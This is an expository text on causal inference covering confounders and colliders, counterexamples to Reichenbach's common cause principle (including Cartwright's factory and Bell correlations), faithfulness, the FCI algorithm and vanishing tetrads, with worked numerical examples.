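The rule about colliders shows that holding fixed everything people can measure before X happens can be harmful, not just unnecessary.

Suppose that anxious parents take their children to the doctor often, and that the children of anxious parents tend to take vitamins when they grow up. Suppose also that children who are frail from birth see the doctor often, and that frail people are more prone to a certain illness as adults. Vitamins have no effect on the illness. The only back-door path is

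vitamins ← anxious parents → doctor visits ← frailty → illness,

and the collider in the middle blocks it.

Suppose half the population has anxious parents and half is frail, independently. People make frequent visits if they have anxious parents, are frail, or both. They take vitamins with probability 0.8 if their parents are anxious and 0.2 otherwise, and fall ill with probability 0.5 if they are frail and 0.1 otherwise. Overall, 30 per cent of people who take vitamins fall ill, and so do 30 per cent of those who don't. This comparison correctly indicates that vitamins have no effect on illness, even though both common causes, parental anxiety and frailty, are hidden.

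A careful researcher might hold childhood visits to the doctor fixed because they are related to health. Among people who went often, about 32 per cent of those who take vitamins fall ill, against about 43 per cent of those who don't. The rates differ because anyone who went often without having anxious parents must have been frail, and people without anxious parents seldom take vitamins. Among people who rarely went, the rate is 10 per cent either way. Three-quarters of the population went often, so the adjustment formula gives a risk of illness of about 0.27 with vitamins and 0.35 without. The researcher would conclude that vitamins prevent the illness.

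In the linear example, holding fixed a measured cause of X increased an existing bias, whereas here adjusting for visits created one. Ignoring variables like this is not safe either. If frequent visits also led people to take vitamins and separately affected the illness, leaving visits out would leave one back-door path open, while holding them fixed would open another. The researcher would then have to measure the parents' anxiety or the frailty as well.

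### What counts as a confounder

The vitamin example also shows a problem with two definitions of "confounder". On one traditional definition, a confounder is a variable that is associated with X, is associated with Y among people with the same X, and is not an effect of X. Childhood doctor visits meet this definition, because 60 per cent of the people who went often take vitamins, against 20 per cent of the others, and among people who take vitamins the illness is about three times as common in those who went often. On another definition, a confounder is a variable that changes the estimated effect when researchers hold it fixed. Visits meet this definition too, but holding them fixed changes the estimate from the correct value of zero to about −0.08.

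Defining a confounder as a common cause of X and Y doesn't work well either. Suppose a job encourages both smoking and exercise. Exercise is not a cause of smoking, yet holding exercise fixed removes all the confounding.

VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the Definition of a Confounder*, tested several definitions against two requirements. Holding all the confounders fixed should be enough to remove confounding, and each confounder should, in some context, help to remove or reduce it. The only definition that met both counts a variable C that precedes X as a confounder if, for some set of other variables, the groups are exchangeable given C and that set, but not given any smaller selection from them.

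By this standard the trait in the example population is a confounder, because the groups are exchangeable when the trait is held fixed but not otherwise. In the smoking case, exercise and the job are both confounders, since holding either one fixed is enough to make the groups exchangeable. Childhood visits are not a confounder, and the vitamin study has none, because people who take vitamins and people who don't are exchangeable with nothing held fixed. VanderWeele and Shpitser call a variable a "surrogate confounder" if it can reduce the bias but not eliminate it, such as an unreliable test for the trait.

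The definition explains confounders in terms of exchangeability, so it has the same difficulty. Researchers can't tell whether a variable is a confounder from its correlations alone. They first need some idea of what causes what.

### Independent errors as the nature of causation

Pearl and Verma's theorem starts from equations that already have a causal direction, with the causes on the right and the effect on the left. Papineau argues that the independence of the errors gives the equations that direction. He wants to explain why people can infer causes from probabilities, something Pearl has called "a gift from the gods".

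An equation on its own has no causal direction. Suppose we roll two dice and call the first result P and the total S. Then S = P + second roll, and the second roll is independent of P. We can also write P = S − second roll, which is equally true, but the second roll is not independent of S, because a total of 12 means that it was a 6. If we treat the second roll as the error term, only the first equation has an independent error, and it is the one with the cause on the right.

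Papineau generalises this into a theory on which X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in a system of deterministic laws whose errors are all independent. The laws are ordered so that each variable depends only on earlier ones and on its own error. The ancestors of Y are the variables it depends on, directly or through others. "Earlier" here refers to the order of the equations, not to time.

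The no-confounding assumption thus becomes part of what causation is. Suppose we write down laws that make the storm depend on the mercury and leave out pressure. Pressure will then contribute to both errors and make them dependent, so the system is not causal and the mercury doesn't cause the storm. The causal Markov condition needs no separate defence, because by the theorem every causal system satisfies it. In practice, though, researchers still have to find out whether the laws they have written down form a causal system.

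The theory also allows for causes that are uncorrelated with their effects. If birth control pills caused exactly as many clots as they prevented, pills and clots would be uncorrelated. A theory that identifies causation with patterns of correlation would then imply that pills don't affect clots. On Papineau's theory, pills are still a cause of clots, because the laws still connect them to clots by two routes.

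Papineau's definition seems to avoid Cartwright's circularity. She had to use the word "cause" to state which factors to hold fixed, while his definition mentions only laws, their order and probabilistic independence. But equations with independent errors are too easy to construct. Suppose that each day somebody notes whether the mercury fell and then spins a wheel that comes up "storm" with probability 0.58 if it did and 0.07 if it didn't. The randomness in the spin is independent of the mercury, and the results have exactly the same probabilities as the weather records. If equations like this count, the definition implies that mercury causes storms.

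Papineau noticed in 2022 that some systems with independent errors have the wrong causal order. To exclude them, he proposed that a system must be "expandable", meaning that it can grow to cover any further correlated variables while its errors remain independent. He expected every false system to fail this test, but the system with the wheel passes. We can add a second wheel that determines whether the pressure dropped, with a probability of 0.98 if the mercury fell and a storm came, 0.59 if only the mercury fell, and so on for the other two cases. The two wheels are independent, and together they reproduce the joint distribution of all three variables. The same method works for any finite list of variables in any order, so expandability excludes nothing unless something else restricts the equations.

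Papineau's 2025 paper requires the equations to be genuine laws. This is the right kind of restriction, since nobody thinks a wheel governs the weather, but it leaves open what makes an equation a law. The natural answer, that the link between mercury and storms would break if someone forced the mercury down with a pump, relies on the causal idea of an intervention. A more promising answer is that laws belong to the simplest system that fits the facts. With pressure first, five probabilities describe the three variables, while the two wheels and the mercury need seven, and we can count these without using causal terms. But simplicity gives the wrong result where influences cancel exactly. Given only pills, pregnancy and clots, the simplest system has no link from pills to clots, and he wanted laws to settle just this kind of case.

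Papineau remains neutral about the nature of laws and uses a distinction between macroscopic and microscopic quantities to exclude some unwanted systems. Papineau (2026) develops the theory at book length. The definition in the two papers is not circular in the way Cartwright's was, but it may become so once someone specifies which equations are laws.

The independence of the errors also needs explaining. Papineau notes that physicists make a similar assumption about microscopic starting conditions when they explain why heat flows from hot to cold, which suggests that such independence is common in nature. In 2022 he traced it to quantum processes that are typically unconnected with one another. Inferring independence from a lack of connection uses the common cause principle again, but here the principle explains a physical fact and is not part of the definition.

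Weinberger, Williams and Woodward's *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation* offers an alternative to theories of what causation is. It describes the features of the actual world that allow causal reasoning to succeed, and the physical basis of those features. It can use causal terms freely because it doesn't try to define them.

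## Correlations that no common cause screens off

Researchers who hold every known common cause fixed and still find a dependence usually suspect that they have missed one. This suspicion rests on the common cause principle, which implies that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and holding it fixed removes the correlation. Philosophers have proposed counterexamples to both parts. Some arise from the way researchers define, measure or collect their variables, while others raise a more basic question about how chance works.

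### Overlapping and coarse variables

Suppose a dart lands at random on a board, with probability 0.1 of landing in region A and 0.3 of landing in region B, and A lies inside B. Every dart that lands in A also lands in B, so the probability of both events is 0.1, whereas it would be 0.03 if they were independent. The throw is a common cause of both events but does not screen them off from each other. If the landing point is a matter of pure chance, no other common cause does either.

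The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests limiting the common cause principle to distinct events, as David Lewis did for causation in general. Typing the letters L-e-w doesn't cause someone to type "Lewis", because it is part of typing "Lewis". The limit is hard to state exactly, because we can draw any two correlated events as overlapping regions in a diagram of possible states, and a ban on all overlap would exclude every correlation. But researchers can usually tell whether two variables are distinct by checking their definitions. Body weight and body mass index are correlated because body mass index is calculated from weight, so no hidden cause is needed to explain the correlation.

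When researchers measure a common cause too coarsely, conditioning on it also leaves some correlation between its effects. Suppose that U, a common cause of X and Y, is low, medium or high with equal probability. X and Y each have probability 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 at the three levels, and they are independent of each other at each level. If the records show only whether U was low, the "not low" cases mix the other two levels. Among these cases, X and Y each have probability 0.7, but they occur together with probability 0.53, rather than the 0.49 expected if they were independent. The remedy is to measure U more finely, though a researcher might mistake the remaining correlation for evidence of a second common cause.

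### Quantities that rise together

In an example by the philosopher Elliott Sober, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for centuries. Sober (2001), in *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices*, argued that two causally independent quantities that keep rising will be correlated, which contradicts the principle. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, reproduces his illustrative figures:

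| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

Both quantities are above their averages in the same half of the years, so the probability that both are above average is 1/2. If they were independent, it would be 1/4.

The economist Kevin Hoover replied that this is an association in a sample, not a correlation between probabilities. Frequencies are a good guide to probabilities when each observation is a fresh draw from a stable distribution, as with balls from an urn. But this year's sea level is close to last year's, and the average keeps moving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this defence may exclude too much, because Reichenbach's sick actors also form a time series. A person who is ill today will probably be ill tomorrow.

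Daniel Steel accepted that the correlation is genuine and attributed it to mixing. Suppose that each quantity is high with probability 0.1 in an early period and 0.9 in an equally long later one, and that the two are independent within each period. Over both periods each is high half the time, but both are high 41 per cent of the time, rather than the 25 per cent expected if they were independent overall. The calculation is the same as for a common cause, with the period in place of U. According to San Pedro, Steel concluded that the principle doesn't apply to data whose probabilities change over time, and that Sober's example is still a counterexample to it.

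San Pedro shows that the date screens off bread prices from sea levels, because both are high in all of the later four years and neither is high in the earlier four. But he can't see how a date could be a cause, and suggests that such a purely formal correlation doesn't need a causal explanation. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems with attempts to explain the example away and with attempts to show that it has no practical consequences.

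Researchers can often avoid this difficulty by comparing changes instead of levels. In Sober's figures, the correlation is 0.99 between the levels and 0.47 between the year-to-year changes. With only seven pairs of changes, unrelated numbers often have a correlation that high. Shared trends sometimes have a common cause, such as population growth, and comparing changes removes much of its influence too. But comparing changes can also hide a real effect if the cause works slowly.

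### Samples selected by a common effect

Selection can create a correlation without any common cause. For example, anxiety and being overweight can be correlated among patients at a blood pressure clinic that recruits people with either trait. *Retrieving the Baby* (Price 2026) describes Second World War bombers that returned with bullet holes in some places and hardly any in others. This pattern arose because aircraft hit in the other places didn't come back, not because gunners aimed where the holes were.

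Price also shows that such correlations can arise without any causes. If we pair the digits of two unrelated irrational numbers, such as π and e, by position and keep only the pairs with at least one even digit, then whenever one digit in a pair is odd, the other must be even.

Selection can also hide a common cause. If two rare diseases both come from faults on the Y chromosome, they are correlated in the general population but not in a clinic that treats only people with a Y chromosome. Researchers who suspect confounding therefore have to ask how cases entered their data. Measuring additional common causes of the two variables won't remove a correlation that selection produced.

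### The chemical factory

In the cases so far, better variables or better data would remove the dependence. Nancy Cartwright (1999), in *Causal Diversity and the Markov Condition*, designed an example in which they would not. An imaginary factory makes a chemical for treating sewage. Each time the process runs, it produces the chemical with probability 0.8, and nothing determines whether it will. Whenever it produces the chemical, it also releases a pollutant, and otherwise it produces neither. Given that the process runs, the chemical and the pollutant occur together with probability 0.8. If the process screened off one from the other, that probability would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

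San Pedro and Suárez (2008), in *The Principle of Common Cause and Indeterminism*, describe how the factory's managers could use the principle to defend themselves. The managers could argue that the process can't be the common cause of the chemical and the pollutant because it doesn't screen one off from the other. They would be wrong, because the process causes both by stipulation.

Researchers who look only at the times when the process runs would find the pollutant whenever the chemical was present and never otherwise. If they believed they had held every common cause fixed, they would wrongly conclude that the chemical produces the pollutant. Gebharter and Retzlaff (2020) point out in *A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation* that pouring the chemical into its tank would not put any pollutant in the other tank. If Cartwright's description is coherent, the association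 between two variables can differ from the effect of one on the other even when no common cause is hidden.

Clark Glymour replied that this factory exists nowhere. An imaginary factory can refute a claim about what causation must be like, but not a claim about how causes behave in the actual world, so the strength of his reply depends on which kind of claim the principle is.

Daniel Hausman and James Woodward replied that the description probably leaves out a step. Perhaps running the process starts a reaction with probability 0.8, and the reaction, once started, always yields both substances. The reaction would then be the common cause and would screen the substances off from each other. Cartwright answered that she had not assumed such a step, and that the reaction's products could also be a matter of chance.

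Gerhard Schurz, whose work Gebharter and Retzlaff discuss, argued against a further common cause that operates alongside the process. Such a cause would probably make the two substances correlated even when the factory was idle, but neither appears then.

A cause that leaves its effects to chance cannot screen them off if they always occur together. Suppose that a cause C does screen off two effects that always occur together, and let p be the probability of each effect given C. The probability of both given C is p, because they always occur together, but it is also p × p, because C screens them off. So p = p², and p must be 0 or 1.

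### Conserved quantities

Nature may contain processes like Cartwright's. Salmon argued that chance combined with a conservation law produces them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a 2 kg brick that falls on a sharp edge and breaks in two. If one piece weighs 1.2 kg, the other must weigh 0.8 kg. If this split happens one time in ten, the two weights occur together with probability 0.1, rather than the 0.01 expected if they were independent. If the place of the break is pure chance, no earlier event screens off one weight from the other.

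In classical physics, which has no such chance events, the exact shape of the brick and the way it lands determine where it breaks, and these details are a common cause that screens off the two weights. Quantum physics offers better examples, such as Bas van Fraassen's case of a particle that hits an atom, which splits into two fragments. Each fragment can fly off in one of two directions with probability 1/2. Because momentum is conserved, the direction of one fragment fixes the direction of the other, so each matching pair of directions occurs with probability 1/2, not the 1/4 expected if the directions were independent. On interpretations of quantum mechanics with genuine chance, nothing before the split determines the directions.

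Salmon called causes of this kind "interactive forks" and did not require them to screen off their effects. Schurz similarly proposed weakening the causal Markov condition. Gebharter and Retzlaff keep the condition but add a non-causal link between the effects, which represents the law governing how a quantity is divided. In their example, a rich uncle leaves six million dollars to his niece and four million to his nephew, but a coin toss decides whether anyone carries out his will. After his death, the niece's wealth predicts the nephew's. The example is weak, because the toss is itself a common cause and screens off one inheritance from the other. The atom is a better example, since it has no separate toss to add to the model.

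### Hausman and Woodward against Cartwright

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defend the causal Markov condition more generally. They argue that it is implicit in the idea that people can use causes to manipulate their effects. If X doesn't cause Y, changing X alone should leave Y unchanged. Once the direct causes of X are fixed, any remaining variation in X comes from influences on X alone and works like a series of small interventions. If Y still varied with X, X would pass a test for being a cause of Y. X and Y must therefore be independent given the direct causes of X, as the condition requires.

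The step about influences on X alone fails for the factory, because when the process runs, a chance event determines both whether there is any chemical and whether there is any pollutant. Hausman and Woodward can reply that nobody could intervene on one product without changing the other, so the two don't have separate mechanisms. That seems right for the moment of production, but not for the tanks, which anyone can fill or empty separately.

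Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, denied that every effect must have a cause of its own. In a toaster, a lever lifts the rack and breaks the electric circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so while the toaster works properly nothing can move the rack without moving the lever. Hausman had argued in 1998 that even effects with the same main cause differ in their lesser causes, such as the things that might disturb them. Cartwright answered that a disturbance often breaks the connection between a cause and its effect instead of adding to the cause's influence. She also thought the requirement would make it impossible to build a bomb that nobody could defuse, and she saw no reason to believe such a bomb is impossible.

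Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, adds that Hausman and Woodward's proof is invalid, and that it assumes that any relation that passes a certain test is causal, not that causes can be used to manipulate effects. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, had already conceded gaps in their argument and rebuilt it, though they still doubted Cartwright's view of how often the causal Markov condition fails.

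The argument does show that the condition requires a separate source of variation for each variable. Whether these sources exist depends on the system. Researchers who suspect that a system lacks them can draw a double-headed arrow between the two variables, as they would for a hidden common cause.

### Bell's inequality

The physicist John Bell showed in 1964 that some quantum correlations cannot come from any hidden common cause of the ordinary kind. In one example, a source sends two photons to distant polarisers, and each photon either passes or is absorbed. An experimenter sets each polariser to 0, 60 or 120 degrees. Quantum mechanics predicts that the photons always do the same thing when the settings are equal, but in only a quarter of pairs when the settings differ. The polarisers can be so far apart that not even light could connect the two measurements.

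Let λ stand for everything in the past that might affect both photons, however complicated. The proof makes three assumptions:

1. Screening off: given λ and the two settings, the two results are independent.
2. Locality: given λ and the setting on one side, the setting on the other side makes no difference to the result.
3. Independence of settings: the various values of λ are equally common whichever settings the experimenters choose.

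The first two assumptions give

P(A & B | a, b, λ) = P(A | a, λ) × P(B | b, λ),

where A and B are the results and a and b are the settings. Now consider equal settings. The photons never differ, so the probability that the first passes and the second is absorbed is zero, and so is the probability of the reverse. A product is zero only if one of its factors is, and working through the possibilities shows that, given λ, each photon is certain to pass or certain to be absorbed. So λ determines what both photons would do at each of the three angles.

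There are three angles and only two possible results, so at least two angles must have the same result. For every λ, then, the photons would agree for at least one of the three pairs of different angles. By the third assumption, the mix of λ is the same for each pair, so we can average over it:

P(agree at 0 and 60) + P(agree at 60 and 120) + P(agree at 0 and 120) ≥ 1.

This is a Bell inequality. The quantum prediction is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4, which violates it. If we count passing as 1 and absorption as −1, agreement in a quarter of pairs is a correlation of −0.5. Suppes and Zanotti's theorem implies that no common cause can screen off three such correlations, because no joint distribution can contain them.

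Real photons never agree perfectly, so experimenters use an inequality that doesn't need perfect agreement. Each side has two settings, a and a′ on one side and b and b′ on the other, and E(a, b) is the average product of the two results. The same three assumptions imply

E(a, b) + E(a, b′) + E(a′, b) − E(a′, b′) ≤ 2.

For a fixed λ, the left-hand side is A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′), where each letter is an average result between −1 and 1. This expression can never exceed 2. Quantum mechanics allows values up to about 2.83, and many experiments have found values above 2. Therefore, at least one of the proof's explicit or background assumptions is false.

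### Which assumption to give up

| Position | What it gives up | Explanation of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bohmian mechanics | Locality | Each measurement can instantly affect the distant particle |
| Interpretations with chance collapse | Screening off | The joint state of the pair leaves both results to one chance event |
| Superdeterminism | Independence of settings | Past events influence both λ and the experimenters' choices |
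| Retrocausality | Independence of settings | The settings affect λ, which lies in their past |
| Many worlds | Single results | Every result occurs, and relations between the particles explain the correlation |

Bohmian mechanics is hard to reconcile with special relativity, and superdeterminism would require the experimenters' choices to be correlated with hidden causes of the particles' behaviour. The same kind of correlation in medicine would undermine randomised trials.

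In 2015, Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens raised another difficulty by showing that any ordinary causal model of the violations needs fine-tuning, whether its extra arrows run between the two sides, from the past to the settings, or backwards in time. A photon passes half the time whatever the setting on the other side, so nobody can use the settings to send a message. For example, if the distant setting does influence the result, its influence must cancel out exactly when we average over λ. Bohmians answer that this cancellation follows from how particle positions are distributed in equilibrium, so it is not a coincidence.

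The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some proofs assume a single common cause for all the correlations. If each correlation can have its own common cause, a common cause explanation is compatible with weak versions of locality and independence. Stronger versions of these conditions rule it out, but researchers cannot test them without observing the hidden causes. According to the encyclopedia, the experiments are therefore not strictly empirical evidence against the principle.

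### Are Bell correlations a selection effect?

Price argues that Bell correlations fall under a familiar exception to the principle, selection bias. His best case is an experiment with two sources, each of which emits a pair of photons. One photon from each pair goes to a middle station, where a joint measurement has four possible results. The other two go to distant polarisers. Over all runs, the results at the polarisers are uncorrelated, but they violate Bell's inequality among runs that share a middle result. Selecting runs by their middle result therefore produces the correlation, just as admission to a clinic produces a correlation among its patients.

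He then extends this to the ordinary experiment with one source. The source could have prepared any of four joint states, and preparing one amounts to selecting it from the four. With settings of 0 and 60 degrees, the photons agree in a quarter of pairs for two of the states and in three-quarters for the other two. If all four states were equally common, the photons would agree half the time, so the correlation would vanish. On this view the first equation in Bell's proof fails, but no influence travels faster than light and the settings remain independent of λ.

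The extension is less convincing than the two-source case. Experimenters don't draw states from a pool of four, so Price has to conjecture that physics without our universe's special low-entropy start would make the four states equally common. He doesn't defend this conjecture in detail. We can also make almost any correlation vanish by mixing in an imagined population where it is reversed. Price accepts that selection doesn't exclude ordinary causes. In his example, a mint makes either normal coins or coins with two identical sides. The two sides are uncorrelated over all coins but correlated within each type, yet the minting is plainly a common cause. Calling Bell correlations a selection effect may remove the need to find a common cause, but it doesn't explain why each joint state has the correlations it has.

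### Where the principle is reliable

San Pedro and Suárez doubt that any criterion identifies common causes in general, and they recommend applying Reichenbach's wherever it works. This is a reasonable policy for most research. Bell correlations are fragile and appear in carefully isolated quantum systems, so they give an epidemiologist no reason to stop looking for a confounder. Most everyday outcomes also have many small influences of their own, as the argument from manipulation requires. The most likely exceptions are products of one reaction and shares of a fixed total.

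The exceptions matter most to researchers who believe they have measured every common cause and interpret the remaining dependence as causal. In the factory, this interpretation is wrong even when they have measured them all. Randomised experiments avoid the mistake. If a coin toss determined when to pour the chemical into its tank, the pollutant would be equally common whether or not the chemical was poured. Cartwright argues in *Causation: One Word; Many Things* that the justification for such experiments does not depend on the causal Markov condition.

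## What patterns in the data can and cannot show about hidden causes

Researchers who can't run an experiment have only the probabilities of the variables they measured. If they measured just two, they can infer almost nothing about hidden causes. In the example population, 21 per cent of people have both the habit and the illness, 29 per cent have only the habit, 9 per cent have only the illness and 41 per cent have neither. The trait U produces all of the dependence, but the four percentages would be the same if the habit caused the illness instead. They would also be the same if the illness led people to take up the habit, with probability 0.70 among ill people and about 0.41 among everyone else.

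Causal structures that can produce the same distribution of the measured variables are observationally equivalent. Any sample is equally probable under all such structures, so no statistical test can favour one over another. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) contrasts this with ordinary prediction, which usually improves with more data. The problem doesn't depend on the particular probabilities either, because a hidden common cause with four values, like Suppes and Zanotti's λ, can reproduce any distribution of two yes-or-no variables.

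### Colds, hay fever and sneezing

More variables can help, and Spirtes (2013), in *Detecting Causal Relations in the Presence of Unmeasured Variables*, gives conditions under which they settle how two variables are related, whether or not hidden causes are at work. Pearl and Verma's example has four variables: having a cold, having hay fever, sneezing and wiping one's nose. Suppose that the probabilities have this pattern:

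1. Colds and hay fever are independent.
2. Given how much people sneeze, neither colds nor hay fever carry any information about nose-wiping.
3. There are no other independencies.

Colds and hay fever are each correlated with sneezing but not with each other. If sneezing caused either one, the path between them would run through a chain or a common cause, and they would be correlated. Sneezing must therefore be a collider on that path, so it causes neither colds nor hay fever. This does not show that colds cause sneezing, because a hidden common cause of colds and sneezing would also put an arrow into sneezing.

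If wiping caused sneezing, or if the two merely shared a hidden cause, sneezing would also be a collider between colds and wiping, so colds and wiping would be independent overall. They are not, so sneezing causes wiping, though the two might also share a hidden cause.

The second independence rules this out. Suppose dust makes people sneeze and also makes them wipe their noses. Suppose also that colds, hay fever and dust each affect half of the population, independently, and that people sneeze if at least one of them is present. People who sneeze wipe their noses with probability 0.8 if there is dust and 0.5 if there isn't. Among people who sneeze, dust affects half of those with a cold and two-thirds of those without one. People who sneeze therefore wipe their noses with probability 0.65 if they have a cold and 0.70 if they don't, so wiping is not independent of colds given sneezing.

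For linear relationships there is a short general proof. Let C, S and W measure colds, sneezing and wiping, with C scaled to have variance 1, and let

S = aC + e and W = bS + f,

where e and f stand for all other influences and are unrelated to C. A hidden common cause of S and W gives e and f a covariance, ω. Then Cov(C, S) = a, Cov(C, W) = ab and Cov(S, W) = b Var(S) + ω. Holding S fixed leaves a covariance between C and W of

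ab − a[b Var(S) + ω] / Var(S) = −aω / Var(S).

The effect of sneezing on wiping, b, has dropped out, so even a strong effect can't hide the hidden cause. The result is zero only if a = 0, meaning colds are irrelevant to sneezing, or ω = 0, meaning there is no confounding.

Researchers need the data on hay fever only to show that sneezing doesn't cause colds. If they already know that colds come first, they can draw the same conclusion from data on colds, sneezing and wiping alone. In real life the pattern would probably not hold, because colds make noses run whether or not people sneeze.

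### Faithfulness

The argument treats each independence as a sign that some causal connection is missing. The causal Markov condition doesn't justify this inference, because it implies that certain variables are independent but never that any are dependent. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines therefore also assume faithfulness, which means that the only independencies in the probabilities are those the causal graph implies.

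Faithfulness fails when causal influences cancel exactly, as when birth control pills cause as many clots as they prevent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gene that codes for a protein and also suppresses another gene that codes for the same protein. The protein's presence may then be independent of whether the first gene is active, even though that gene codes for it.

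The main argument for faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence, with probability zero if nature drew the strengths of the effects at random from a continuous range. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, add that statisticians already rely on something similar when they drop a variable from a study because its regression coefficient is near zero. But the assumption is strong. They report that four variables can have 18,300 different sets of independencies, and that graphs without hidden variables can faithfully represent fewer than 1,000 of them. Cartwright and Holly Andersen argue that violations are common. Violations seem most likely in bodies and machines that regulate themselves, where cancellation is not a coincidence.

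Near-cancellation is a more serious problem, because faithfulness permits it. In an example from Robins and colleagues, X is smoking, Y is a later disease and Z stands for all their common causes, each with variance 1. Z affects X with strength 0.9 and Y with strength −0.8, while X affects Y with strength 0.72. The correlation of X and Y is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, so faithfulness excludes this case. If the −0.8 were −0.78, the correlation would be 0.018 and faithfulness would permit the case. But researchers would need about 24,000 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation that small. With far fewer, they would probably treat X and Y as independent and conclude that smoking does not cause the disease.

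The sneezing pattern can also nearly hold when there is a hidden common cause. Suppose that colds and hay fever irritate the nose, and that this irritation, which nobody measures, makes people both sneeze and wipe. Sneezing itself has no effect on wiping. If irritation has a correlation of 0.5 with colds, 0.99 with sneezing and 0.7 with wiping, then sneezing and wiping have a correlation of 0.69, all of it due to irritation. But sneezing is such a good measure of irritation that holding sneezing fixed leaves a correlation of only 0.011 between colds and wiping. With 1,000 people, a test at the 5 per cent threshold would detect this correlation about 6 per cent of the time, so researchers would nearly always find the pattern that supposedly rules out a hidden common cause.

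### The FCI algorithm

With more than a few variables, researchers leave this kind of reasoning to a computer. The standard procedure that allows for hidden common causes is the Fast Causal Inference algorithm, or FCI, which Spirtes and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It works as follows:

1. Link every pair of variables, and put a circle, meaning "not known", at both ends of each link.
2. Remove the link between two variables if they are independent given some set of the others, and record that set. The algorithm tries the empty set first, then larger sets of neighbouring variables.
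3. Find each case where A and C are both linked to B but not to each other. If B is not in the set that separated A from C, B is a collider, so put arrowheads at B on both links.
4. Test the remaining pairs again with a wider choice of sets, remove any further links, and repeat step 3.
5. Apply a list of rules that fill in more marks until none of them applies.

Step 4 is necessary because, with hidden causes, the set that separates two variables may include variables not linked to either. According to *Comparative Benchmarking of Causal Discovery Techniques* (2017), this step can make the running time grow exponentially with the number of variables. A faster version omits the tests in Step 4, but its result is slightly less informative.

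In the sneezing example, FCI starts with six links. It removes the one between colds and hay fever with the empty set, and those from colds and hay fever to wiping with the set containing sneezing. Sneezing is not in the empty set, so it is a collider between colds and hay fever, and both links get an arrowhead at sneezing. But sneezing did separate colds from wiping, so it isn't a collider between those two, and its link to wiping can't have an arrowhead at sneezing. That leaves

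colds o→ sneezing ←o hay fever, and sneezing → wiping.

The result is called a partial ancestral graph. It represents every causal graph, with any number of hidden variables, that implies the same independencies among the measured variables. An arrowhead at B on the link between A and B means B does not cause A in any of those graphs. A plain end at A means A causes B in all of them, perhaps through other variables. A circle at A means the graphs differ on whether A causes B, or the algorithm could not determine whether they agree.

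| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other, and they share a hidden common cause |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A; A causes B, they share a hidden common cause, or both |
| A o–o B | Either may cause the other, and they may share a hidden common cause |

An arrow from A to B doesn't by itself rule out a hidden common cause of the two. It does rule one out if some third variable has an arrowhead into A and no link to B. For example, the arrow from sneezing to wiping rules out a hidden common cause because colds have an arrowhead into sneezing and no link to wiping.

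In *Automated Search for Causal Relations*, Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues applied FCI to a 1968 study of 10,318 high school seniors in Wisconsin. The result had an arrow from parental encouragement to college plans, with no hidden common cause, and a link with two circles between family status and IQ. They calculated that 6 per cent of students would plan to go to college if all parents gave little encouragement, and 57 per cent if all gave a lot. The arrow implies that parents don't respond to what their children already plan, which is hard to believe without other evidence.

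Experiments have occasionally provided such evidence. A biologist collected 45 samples of marsh grass in North Carolina and measured 14 properties of the soil. Ordinary regressions gave conflicting results about which properties affected growth. With both FCI and a simpler algorithm that assumes no hidden causes, acidity was the only property that could be directly linked to growth. In a later greenhouse experiment, acidity affected growth at every level of salt, whereas salt affected it only at an intermediate acidity that was rare in the wild samples. This is encouraging, but it is a single case that the algorithm's developers chose.

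FCI also has a version for samples selected by a common effect, such as the patients at the blood pressure clinic. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013) shows that the procedure remains correct if researchers reinterpret the marks, though they generally learn less.

### Patterns other than independence

A causal graph with hidden causes can restrict the probabilities of the measured variables even when it implies no independence among them. Pearl published one such restriction, the instrumental inequality, in 1995. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets a letter recommending vitamins, and the letter can affect health only by getting people to take them. Hidden causes may affect both who takes vitamins and who stays well, so the graph implies no independence among the three variables. Now suppose that 70 per cent of people with a letter take vitamins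 and stay well, while 40 per cent of people without one take vitamins and fall ill. If everyone took vitamins, at least 70 per cent would stay well and at least 40 per cent would fall ill, which is impossible. The letter must therefore affect health in some other way, or the coin toss didn't decide who got it.

In general, with Z for the letter, X for the vitamins and Y for health, the assumptions imply for each value x that

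P(X = x & Y = 1 | Z = 1) + P(X = x & Y = 0 | Z = 0) ≤ 1,

and the same with the two values of Z exchanged. Each term is at most the probability of that outcome if everyone had X = x, and the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1. The test works in one direction only, since data that satisfy the inequality may still come from a population where the assumptions are false. Economists and epidemiologists use variables like the letter mainly to estimate effects.

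Another restriction applies when a hidden cause has several measured effects. Spirtes and colleagues describe a survey that asked 335 schoolboys in British Columbia 20 questions about exam nerves. If a few hidden traits cause all the answers, every answer depends on the others whatever researchers hold fixed, so FCI would return a graph made entirely of circles. But suppose that a single trait causes four answers, and that its correlations with them are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The correlation between any two answers is then the product of their correlations with the trait, so

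0.72 × 0.42 = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024.

Four answers can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a product of two correlations. If a single hidden trait causes all four answers, the three products are equal. Charles Spearman used such equalities, called vanishing tetrads, in 1904 to argue for a single factor of intelligence. If one trait causes the first two answers and another causes the last two, and the traits have a correlation of 0.5, the products can be 0.3024, 0.0756 and 0.0756. The tetrads can thus show how many hidden causes there are and which answers each affects.

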